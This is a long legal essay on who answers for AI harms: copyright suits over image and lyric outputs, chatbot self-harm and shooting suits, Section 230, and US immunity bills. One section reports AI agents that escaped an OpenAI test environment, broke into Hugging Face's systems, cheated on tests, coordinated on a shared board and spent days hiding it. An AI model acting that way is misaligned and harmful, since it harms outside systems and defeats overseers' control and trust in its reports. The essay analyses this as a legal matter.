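The argument depends on a real difference between the two kinds of machine. A Betamax owner could record *Star Wars* only when a station was showing it. A Midjourney subscriber can get a picture of Chewbacca without supplying one, because Midjourney trained its model on images of him. The model also adds the fur, lighting and background. In the MiniMax case, the studios allege that outputs often contained costumes, accessories and other details that the user had not specified.

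In Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a filing in which each side set out its case, the studios call Midjourney's service a "virtual vending machine". The comparison is useful because a vending machine's customer presses the button but doesn't make the drink, while the owner stocks the machine and takes the money.

Midjourney responds that its users "prompt the tool to create or animate images". It plans to argue that the studios suing it cannot show volition, the deliberate act of copying. The Ninth Circuit requires volition, as the Second Circuit did in Cablevision, Midjourney's best precedent. Like Midjourney's computers, Cablevision's responded automatically to requests, and the appeals court did not think choosing which channels to offer made the company the copier.

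A Cablevision customer chose a particular programme and got an exact recording of it, but someone who types a few words into an image generator does not know exactly what he will get. The less he specifies, the harder it is to call the picture his. If he asks for "a superhero on a rooftop" and gets Spider-Man, the developer has contributed almost everything that makes the picture infringing. If he uploads his own scan of a Spider-Man comic and asks the service to animate it, he has supplied the character, and the service looks more like a photocopier. Judges may end up deciding by type of request instead of giving one answer for all outputs.

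Many disputes will be about requests in between, such as "Spider-Man on a rooftop". The user has chosen the character, but his words contain none of the drawing that copyright protects. The studios seem to have the better argument. A customer who asks an illustrator for a picture of Spider-Man may be liable too, but the illustrator still made the picture. Likewise, in the Cablevision court's own example, the shop assistant made the copy when a customer handed him a book. Midjourney would reply that an illustrator decides to draw and a computer program doesn't. If judges accept that, a company could avoid direct liability for almost anything by automating it.

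Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) were also divided over whether the safe harbour covers image generators. Midjourney says the studios could have sent takedown notices. Robert Rosenberg, an entertainment lawyer, objected that Midjourney created the works itself, unlike YouTube, which hosted works its users uploaded. The safe harbour therefore depends on much the same question as direct liability, namely who made the infringing work.

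Direct claims over outputs can be laborious for plaintiffs because outputs differ, and a court may have to compare each one with the original and consider fair use separately. Midjourney says some of the images are criticism, commentary or ordinary fan art. Plaintiffs could find it simpler to win a claim over a training set that contains thousands of films than to win claims over thousands of pictures one at a time.

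Even if a court decided that the developer made the copy, others could still be liable. Someone who puts an infringing picture in an advertisement makes and distributes copies of their own. *AI Copyright Is Three Problems and Your Contract Covers One* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a November 2026 Congressional Research Service briefing as showing that the risk falls on whoever publishes an output.

### When the plaintiff's lawyer writes the prompt

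The studios' lawyers generated the sample images in the MiniMax case themselves. Copyright owners often create their own evidence this way. In the Moorhouse case, Brennan copied Moorhouse's story as a test, and in the Sony Betamax case, William Griffiths, a home viewer named as a defendant, was a client of the studios' law firm. This practice matters more for generative AI because the person who typed the request may be the legal infringer.

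Nanonoble, the Singapore company that operates Hailuo with MiniMax, has countersued the studios for breaking its terms of use by generating the images, and wants them to cover its losses if they win, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. If a court accepted this, copyright owners who tested a service could have to pay for the infringement they found, which seems a good reason to reject it. But a company might use its terms this way to shift the cost of infringement to users without winning the argument about volition.

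Midjourney asked how the studios suing it had generated their images. If the studios' lawyers needed hundreds of attempts, Midjourney could argue that the lawyers' persistence produced the result. As the title of Tushnet's *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) indicates, the studios need not disclose prompts that didn't generate material in their complaint. Those prompts would have been useful evidence of how readily the service infringes. Midjourney's own records could still show what subscribers typed and received.

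### Courts outside the United States

Judges in China and Germany have already ruled on who answers for outputs.

| Court | What the user supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou Internet Court, February 2024 | A request naming Ultraman | Website liable, 10,000 yuan |
| Hangzhou Internet Court, 2024, upheld on appeal that December | Pictures of Ultraman | Platform liable for helping its users, 30,000 yuan |
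| Munich Regional Court, November 2025 | Simple requests for song lyrics | OpenAI directly liable |
| High Court in London, November 2025 | Not decided, because Getty dropped its copyright claim over outputs | Model not an infringing copy |

Both Chinese cases were about Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. The Guangzhou defendant ran a website that sold AI image generation and passed users' prompts to another company's model. The court held that the defendant had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character. The defendant had also breached its duty of care, because it had no complaints system, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its images as AI-generated. The court ordered it to block prompts that would normally produce images of Ultraman, but refused to order it to delete training data because it had not trained the model. So a deployer can be liable in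 China for infringing images produced by a model that another company built.

In a Hangzhou case, users of an AI platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models, which other users could use to draw him. The court held the platform liable for helping users infringe, because Ultraman was famous, the infringement was obvious and the platform had taken no reasonable steps to stop it. It did not treat the platform as the direct infringer, because users had supplied the pictures.

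The Guangzhou court required the website to keep its service from producing Ultraman at all, while the Hangzhou court required the platform to act on infringement that it should have noticed. The difference makes sense if responsibility falls on whoever supplies the protected material. It also gives a platform that cannot inspect every upload a more manageable duty. An American court might well clear the Hangzhou platform of contributory infringement, because under *Cox* it is not enough that a company should have known about the infringement.

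The German plaintiff was GEMA, the collecting society that sued Grundig over tape recorders in the 1950s. It chose nine well-known German songs and showed that ChatGPT reproduced their lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that users are responsible for what they ask the model to write. The Munich court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data and had built and run the models, and the requests had done little to determine the output. OpenAI's argument would have been stronger if a user had pasted in half the lyrics and asked for the rest.

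In 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company that generates songs. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, lists four infringements, including copying for training in the United States and reproducing songs in the outputs.

These German judgments count against the prediction that courts will hold developers of general-purpose tools liable only if they encouraged the misuse. ChatGPT has lawful uses, and GEMA did not need to show that OpenAI had encouraged users to request lyrics. The OpenAI judgment was open to appeal, so it is not yet a decisive counterexample. It is also less surprising because German courts had already held Grundig responsible for a recorder with lawful uses.

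### Is the model itself a copy?

A copyright owner can avoid the argument about users if the model is a copy of the owner's work. Anyone who distributes the model would then be distributing copies, whatever users ask it to do. The Munich court took this view in both cases. In the Suno judgment, it compared a model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which discards some information but still contains the work.

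The London High Court reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim over training in the United Kingdom because it could not show that any had taken place there. It also dropped its copyright claim over outputs after Stability blocked the requests that had produced them. Getty's remaining copyright argument was that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, like a model, could be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

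Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because early versions of Stability's model sometimes put Getty's watermark on pictures. Stability blamed users for those pictures too, but the judge held Stability responsible because it controlled the model's training data. Trade mark law applies different tests from copyright law, so the ruling does not settle who makes a copy, but the judge's reasoning is similar to the studios' argument against Midjourney.

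The Munich and London rulings may differ mostly because of the evidence. GEMA extracted the songs from the models with simple requests, whereas Getty did not establish that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to be similarly practical and to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies, including defendants in the *Andersen* case, but this forecast does not simply favour his former clients. A model would count as a copy of the famous songs it reproduces on request, but would be lawful with respect to the many works that nobody can extract from it.

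Lemley and Cooper find that result unsatisfying as policy. One difficulty is that a developer releasing a model cannot know how easily people will later extract a work from it. Suppose someone publishes a simple method for recovering novels from an open-weight model two years after its release. The file has not changed, but it might now count as a copy of those novels, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies. By contrast, a company that runs its model as a service could at least add a filter.

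In December 2025 the judge in Getty's British case let it appeal on whether a model is an infringing copy. If the appeal judges agreed with the Munich court that a model can be a copy of works it has memorised, publishing a model that had memorised copyrighted photographs could expose its developer to liability in Britain, even if no British user had ever asked it for a picture. This would reverse part of the prediction that liability follows control, which implied that developers of open-weight models were safer because they cannot supervise their users. Those developers could instead be liable because they give the model itself to the public.

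## Who do courts hold responsible when an AI system causes injury or breaks into computers?

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike a studio's lost licence fee, a life can't be replaced with money, and a break-in at a hospital or a water company could disable services that thousands of people need.

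Most of these lawsuits rest on state law about negligence, defective products and unfair business practices. The U.S. Supreme Court interprets federal copyright law, but it generally cannot decide what counts as a defective product under California law. Its Cox Communications ruling therefore does not bind state courts in injury cases, and states may reach different answers.

Sony never saw what its customers taped, but a developer that runs its own chatbot can often detect that a user is in danger and can change the model for everyone within days, so a plaintiff can argue that it should have acted. A developer of an open-weight model usually can't do either once people have downloaded it.

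An AI agent may also do something harmful that nobody asked for. Secondary liability requires wrongdoing by someone else, so if no person did wrong, the plaintiff has to show that the developer itself broke the law.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. She accused Google of helping to develop the service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the app was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers.

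The company had argued that an app is not a product. Conway treated it as one for Garcia's complaints about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for complaints about ideas expressed in the conversations. The ruling only allowed Garcia to proceed, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question of whether an app is a product as still open. The parties settled before any court decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

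Product liability has traditionally covered physical goods, not services. A plaintiff suing over a product can often win by showing that the design was defective, without proving that anyone was careless. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should extend the doctrine to the features of social media platforms. But a plaintiff who cannot use product liability can still sue for negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users.

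Character Technologies also invoked the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and older cases gave its argument some support. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, partly because the song was protected speech. Judge Conway was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech at all. Even if it is, a chatbot, unlike a song, responds to one person and may have been told that he is in crisis. A court could require the service to respond safely to that information without banning any opinion. Such a rule would be hard to write, because a requirement to avoid distressing subjects could stop the chatbot from talking usefully to a bereaved parent.

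The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on suicide. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed the product to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for references to self-harm.

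OpenAI answered that the teenager had broken its terms of use and worked around its safety filters. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, its lawyers said the model had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer accused the company of releasing the GPT-4o model despite concerns about its flattery and safety. Mondaq reports that the court has not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether the product was defective or whether it caused the death.

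The 100 referrals could help OpenAI by suggesting that its safeguard often worked as designed, or help the Raines by suggesting that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. A jury may ask why a service that could detect a crisis 100 times never ended the conversation or alerted a person, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage. Causation will be hard to prove in any of these cases because many things contribute to a suicide, and courts have often treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to earlier wrongs.

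In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' mental decline. In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Families suing OpenAI over deaths were still in court on 1 December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). These cases have produced settlements and rulings on whether claims can proceed, but no judgment holding a chatbot developer liable for a death.

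In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case over a different kind of injury, a man sued because ChatGPT had falsely accused him of wrongdoing. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company's warnings about errors and extensive efforts to reduce them showed that it was not negligent. OpenAI's safeguards helped its defense here, although safeguards can count against a company under copyright's vicarious liability.

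Another defamation suit has gone less smoothly for the developer. The activist Robby Starbuck says that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and that the chatbot's output included statements to that effect. In July 2026 a Delaware judge left open whether Google had done so, according to Claims Journal (2026). A chatbot's output is poor evidence of its design, since a model can generate a false account of its design as easily as any other false statement.

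### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post. If a man libels his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but generally not Facebook. The protection is much stronger than the copyright safe harbour, because a service keeps it even if it ignores complaints. Section 230 does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content.

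That wording does not seem to cover sentences that a chatbot composes. Christopher Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the statute, said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates illegal content, "Section 230 will not be a defense", according to the magazine Reason. The law professor Eugene Volokh also argued against immunity, on the practical ground that someone libelled on Facebook can still sue the person who wrote the post, but someone libelled by a chatbot could sue nobody if its developer were immune.

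Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argued in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that liability would depend on technical details, because a system that copies a passage from a website is more like a search engine than one that writes its own paragraph. They opposed blanket immunity, but found many obstacles to holding developers liable even without it. For example, a developer might lack the state of mind that a particular claim requires. They also urged courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage. If quoting were immune and summarising were not, developers would have a reason to build systems that quote, even where a careful summary would be safer.

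Two rulings by Judge Richard Seeborg in March 2026 support this emphasis on design. Both concerned Facebook and Instagram advertisements that lured people into buying Chinese penny stocks that scammers were about to sell. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text. Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 because, although the scammers had supplied the idea, the text was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the victims alleged only that Meta's software had shown the advertisements to more people, and Seeborg ruled that Section 230 barred their claims.

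Seeborg's reasoning resembles the Munich court's view that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for song lyrics that its model produced in response to a simple request. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that Seeborg's decision can be read to mean that Section 230 does not protect newly created material but may protect text that a model repeats word for word from a user or a web page.

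The *Bouck* victims still lost in June, when Seeborg dismissed their case under a federal securities statute that bars state-law suits of this kind. They had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta itself made the false statements, but that argument brought their case within the securities statute. A plaintiff who defeats a Section 230 defence must still prove the rest of the case.

Rulings elsewhere are mixed. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), a law firm's survey, cites a 2024 decision that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts. It also cites the Third Circuit's 2024 ruling that TikTok could be sued for recommending a dangerous challenge to a child, because the court regarded the recommendation as TikTok's own act. In March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, alleging that its Grok chatbot had turned photographs of them into sexual images.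 *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the suit as a possible test of Section 230. Under Seeborg's reasoning, xAI would have a weak defence, because the teenagers' photographs were innocent until Grok altered them.

A developer that argues generated text is its own speech, protected by the First Amendment, will find it harder to argue that the text is someone else's, as Section 230 requires. Crowell & Moring warn that generated text could lose both protections. In August 2026 a federal judge held that California could regulate social media feeds because they mostly reflect users' own interests and are not the platform's expression. Chatbot companies could face a similar argument about replies shaped by what the user wrote.

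Losing on Section 230 is also becoming more expensive. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a company refused immunity cannot appeal immediately, so it may have to go through a whole trial first. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) argues that this will hurt small services most. The ruling also gives developers more reason to settle cases they might have won on appeal.

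### When a user hurts someone else

Most of the suits described so far concern people who harmed themselves, but a widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 she replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

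Another suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Seeborg refused to pause it while related cases proceed in state court. OpenAI can't answer a claim over the mother's death by saying that the victim broke its terms of use, as it did with Raine, because her son was the one using the product.

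Injury suits most resemble the copying cases when a user has used a tool to do wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court's closest case outside copyright is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman from the terrorist group Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal law that covers anyone who aids an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that the companies knew the group was using their sites to recruit and had not done enough to remove it.

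The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Thomas, who later wrote the Cox Communications opinion, held that a helper is liable only if it consciously and culpably takes part in the wrong to help it succeed. The weaker the link between a defendant's help and the particular attack, the more plaintiffs must show about the defendant's knowledge and intent. The sites had treated Islamic State like any other user, and the Court called their recommendation software "agnostic" about content. Thomas left room for liability where someone provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to terrorists would itself be culpable help.

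If someone asks a chatbot to help plan a shooting, its answers are about his plan, so they are much more closely connected to the crime than a recommended video would be. But OpenAI may know no more about him than Twitter knew about the Istanbul gunman, unless its systems flagged the conversation or an employee read it. The widow will probably do better with a negligence claim, which doesn't require proof that OpenAI meant to help. The usual obstacle to such a claim is that people have no general duty to control strangers. Seeborg allowed the negligence claim in *Bouck* at first, because the victims alleged that Meta had actively helped make the advertisements. A court could likewise find that answering a question is an action, and that a chatbot's developer must take reasonable care in how it answers.

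Gun makers have a protection that AI developers lack. After American cities sued them over shootings, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005. It bars most civil suits against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The act makes exceptions for some design defects, for sellers who supply a gun to someone they should know is dangerous, and for companies that knowingly break a law on the sale or marketing of guns.

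Mexico tried to use the last exception by accusing American manufacturers of aiding dealers who illegally sold guns that reached drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan, relying on *Taamneh*, wrote that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. It had mainly accused them of failing to police dealers, most of whom they supplied only through wholesalers. Mexico also objected to guns with Spanish-language names, but Kagan noted that many law-abiding buyers might like them too.

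Gun makers can still face claims over their advertising. Families of children and teachers murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 accused Remington of marketing its rifle for combat-style attacks, in breach of Connecticut's law on unfair trade practices. The state's highest court let that claim proceed in 2019, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022. The claim resembles inducement in *Grokster* because it got past the federal statute shielding gun makers on the basis of the company's own promotion, not merely its sale of a dangerous product.

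The gun cases are only partly a guide to AI. Congress passed a statute protecting gun makers, which suggests that it did not trust ordinary state law to protect them, and it has passed no equivalent for AI developers. The statute's exception for sellers who supply a dangerous person is also more relevant to a chatbot company than to Smith & Wesson, because a chatbot company deals directly with its users, who may tell it what they intend to do, while a manufacturer that sells through wholesalers never meets the buyer.

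### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Some agents got out of the test environment they were supposed to stay in and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get data that would improve their scores. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the breach. They had been cheating on the tests and spent days trying to hide it.

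On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, which makes it illegal to knowingly access a computer system without permission or cause someone else to do so. CNBC reported that this seemed to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm done by its rogue AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

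Hugging Face is not a party to the lawsuit. The anti-hacking law lets the owner of a computer system sue, but LASST does not own the system the agents entered, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law instead. That law lets people challenge illegal business practices that cost them money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. That argument has a reasonable chance, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI can still reply that LASST exists to campaign about dangerous technology and was only doing its ordinary work.

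LASST asks for an injunction forbidding OpenAI, including its agents, from entering other people's computers without permission. It does not seek damages, which private plaintiffs cannot get under the Unfair Competition Law. Taken literally, the injunction would mostly repeat existing law, though violating it would bring separate penalties. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. OpenAI called the breach "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

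A California statute in force since January 2026 bars any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, so OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that its agents acted alone. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint's conclusion that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer. But the statute does not make anybody liable. LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI, still has to prove every part of its claim, and OpenAI may argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

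The hardest part of LASST's case is probably the word "knowingly". LASST says that the agents knew they lacked permission, and that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. Whether software can know something in the legal sense is unsettled. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that it had not known the advertisements were fraudulent because software had reviewed them. Seeborg found this argument "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software, but Goldman criticised him for not addressing when a machine knows anything. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators the day after LASST sued that autonomous systems raise similar difficulties for criminal laws that require human intent.

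The claim about OpenAI's staff avoids that puzzle but needs strong evidence that they expected a break-in or deliberately avoided finding out about one. LASST points out that OpenAI ran the tests without the automatic filters that normally stop dangerous cyber activity. There is an innocent reason for that, since a test of what agents can do would reveal little if filters kept blocking them. But removing the filters made containing the agents more important, and a jury could easily find that OpenAI had been careless. That would not prove knowledge, so a negligence suit by Hugging Face would fit the facts better.

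OpenAI's position would be weaker after another breach, because a developer that knows its agents have escaped from tests, and runs more tests with the same protections, will find it much harder to say that it did not expect them to escape. Napster similarly lost its main defence once record companies told it which files were infringing. The complaint against OpenAI lists other intrusions that became public after July, including one that took place in May at the software repository RubyGems and others at Australian government websites.

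### Is the video recorder a useful comparison?

Defenders of the comparison can argue that chatbots, like recorders, have many lawful uses, and that a ruling on the tool affects all of them. A developer that feared ruinous damages might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide, which would fail people who find it easier to raise the subject with a machine. Judge Ferguson's worry about courts designing products also has some weight here, since a jury in a case like Raine's would have to decide how a language model should have replied to thousands of messages. The principle that protected Sony also applies outside copyright. In *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, as in the Cox Communications case, the Court refused to treat a company as an accomplice merely because it knew that some customers would do wrong.

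The main objection is that the studios accused Sony of helping other people to infringe, and the staple article rule addresses that kind of claim. Garcia and the Raines say instead that the product was dangerous to an ordinary user. If a Betamax had caught fire and burned down a house, Sony could not have defended itself by showing how many viewers taped programmes lawfully.

A chatbot also writes its own replies, and its developer can keep improving it. Waiting for proof of harm was tolerable for home taping, but it is a much worse policy for chatbots, because that proof would consist of more deaths.

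The comparison with copying technology is therefore most useful for open-weight models and for the parts of suits like the Florida State one that accuse a developer of aiding a criminal. It helps little in design defect cases, because courts already have long experience with those involving cars, medicines and machinery.

The Betamax ruling does not help with Hugging Face. A Betamax did nothing until a customer set it to record, but OpenAI had built the agents, chosen the test and started it, so there was no customer to blame. The closest parallel in the copying cases is a minor part of the Cablevision dispute, the brief storage of every programme before any customer had asked for a recording. Outside copyright, a better comparison is a demolition firm, which is strictly liable if its work cracks a neighbour's wall. Ohm urged the senators to consider a similar rule for AI agents that kill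 or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

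## Which of the old bargains appear in AI liability laws and bills?

The copying cases suggested that legislatures would act late and offer AI developers either conditional immunity or a payment scheme. Legislators have drafted several forms of conditional immunity since 2025. But the laws they have passed mostly add duties or remove defences, and give developers little immunity in exchange.

### Immunity for other people's misuse

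On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation, which recommended that states not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. This would protect AI developers roughly as the staple article rule protected Sony, the maker of the Betamax, but with fewer conditions, since Sony's protection depended on the recorder having substantial lawful uses. The recommendation is even closer to the 2005 statute that protects American gun makers.

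The framework isn't binding unless Congress turns it into law, and Congress would have to decide what "penalise" means. A fine is clearly a penalty, but damages paid to a victim's family are usually compensation, so suits like the one over the Florida State University shooting might continue.

By the autumn, administration officials were praising lawsuits as an alternative to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety depends on making sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent's position is compatible with the March framework if a developer is liable when its own agents break into a company but not when a customer uses its model to commit a crime. The two conflict when a chatbot answers a criminal's questions, because the developer's model generated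 the answers but someone else committed the crime.

The administration has also relied on promises. On 29 September AI executives signed a commitment to safety principles that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Neither step gives an injured person a new right to sue.

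### Immunity in return for publication

The closest AI counterpart to section 512, the safe harbour for online services, is Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it. It would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer must have published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and must have published a report on the model's risk assessments at the time of release.

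A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human involvement, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers "frontier" models, which took more than 10²⁶ calculations or more than $100 million of computing to train.

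The immunity would therefore apply only to the worst harms. A company whose model injured one person would face ordinary state law, but one whose model helped someone kill 100 people with a nerve agent would be immune even if it had been negligent. One argument for this is that only a catastrophe could bankrupt a large developer, so fear of liability for catastrophes is most likely to keep a useful product off the market. But the bill has no fund for victims. American nuclear operators also have limited liability for large accidents, but a 1957 law requires them to carry insurance and share the cost.

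The conditions are also easier to satisfy than those of section 512, which requires a website to remove a particular film when the owner complains. Under SB 3444 the developer writes its own protocol, which needs only a "high-level summary" of its tests, risk thresholds and safeguards. No official decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

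The bill's legislative record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that it went to the Senate's Assignments Committee the day Cunningham introduced it. That spring, Illinois legislators passed a different frontier AI bill, SB 315, which requires independent audits.

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act (*S. 2081*, 2025) in June 2025. The bill would make an AI developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. If a doctor relied on an AI system that suggested the wrong dose, the patient could sue the doctor but generally not the developer. American courts treat drug makers somewhat similarly, since a maker can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor.

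To qualify, the developer would have to publish and maintain a model card, which describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations, and a model specification, which sets out how the developer wants the model to behave. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known ways the product fails. It could redact trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety and it justified the redaction in writing.

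The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity for harm that the delay caused. This condition is better designed than any in SB 3444 because it makes the developer keep looking after its product and ties the penalty to the harm. The immunity also would not cover recklessness, fraud or use outside professional work, so it would not have affected the families' suits against Character Technologies and OpenAI.

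Lummis's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025, a date that has long passed.

### Duties and audits in return for fewer state rules

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (separate from Lummis's RISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares their penalties, which reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. These laws punish a developer for breaking its own plan or failing to report a serious incident, but they do not determine who must compensate an injured person.

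In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Developers would accept similar duties nationwide, and independent organisations licensed by the government would check their work. In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A year earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a much broader ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

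This looks like the bargain in section 512, which protects websites from claims for damages, but the draft would protect developers only from some state regulation. It would preserve common-law remedies "including product liability claims", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

Obernolte then turned the parts on frontier models into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which he introduced in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Trahan among the bill's five original cosponsors. Under the bill, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a risk plan, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in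 revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed organisation to assess its safeguards at least every six months.

Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and ignoring a suspension order would cost up to $10 million a day. Federal and state attorneys general would collect the penalties.

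The bill's restrictions on states are narrower than the draft's but have no expiry date. States could not impose new obligations on developers about disclosure, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but they could still protect children from chatbots. The restrictions don't cover compensation, so a state could apparently still make developers strictly liable for a catastrophe.

The bill grants one immunity, to the organisations that assess developers. Nobody could sue a licensed assessor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence of that misconduct, and an assessor that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. Some protection is reasonable, because assessors who feared lawsuits might leave the market, as some suppliers of implant materials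 did. But this rule would also protect a careless assessor, whose main incentive to be careful would be the threat of losing its licence.

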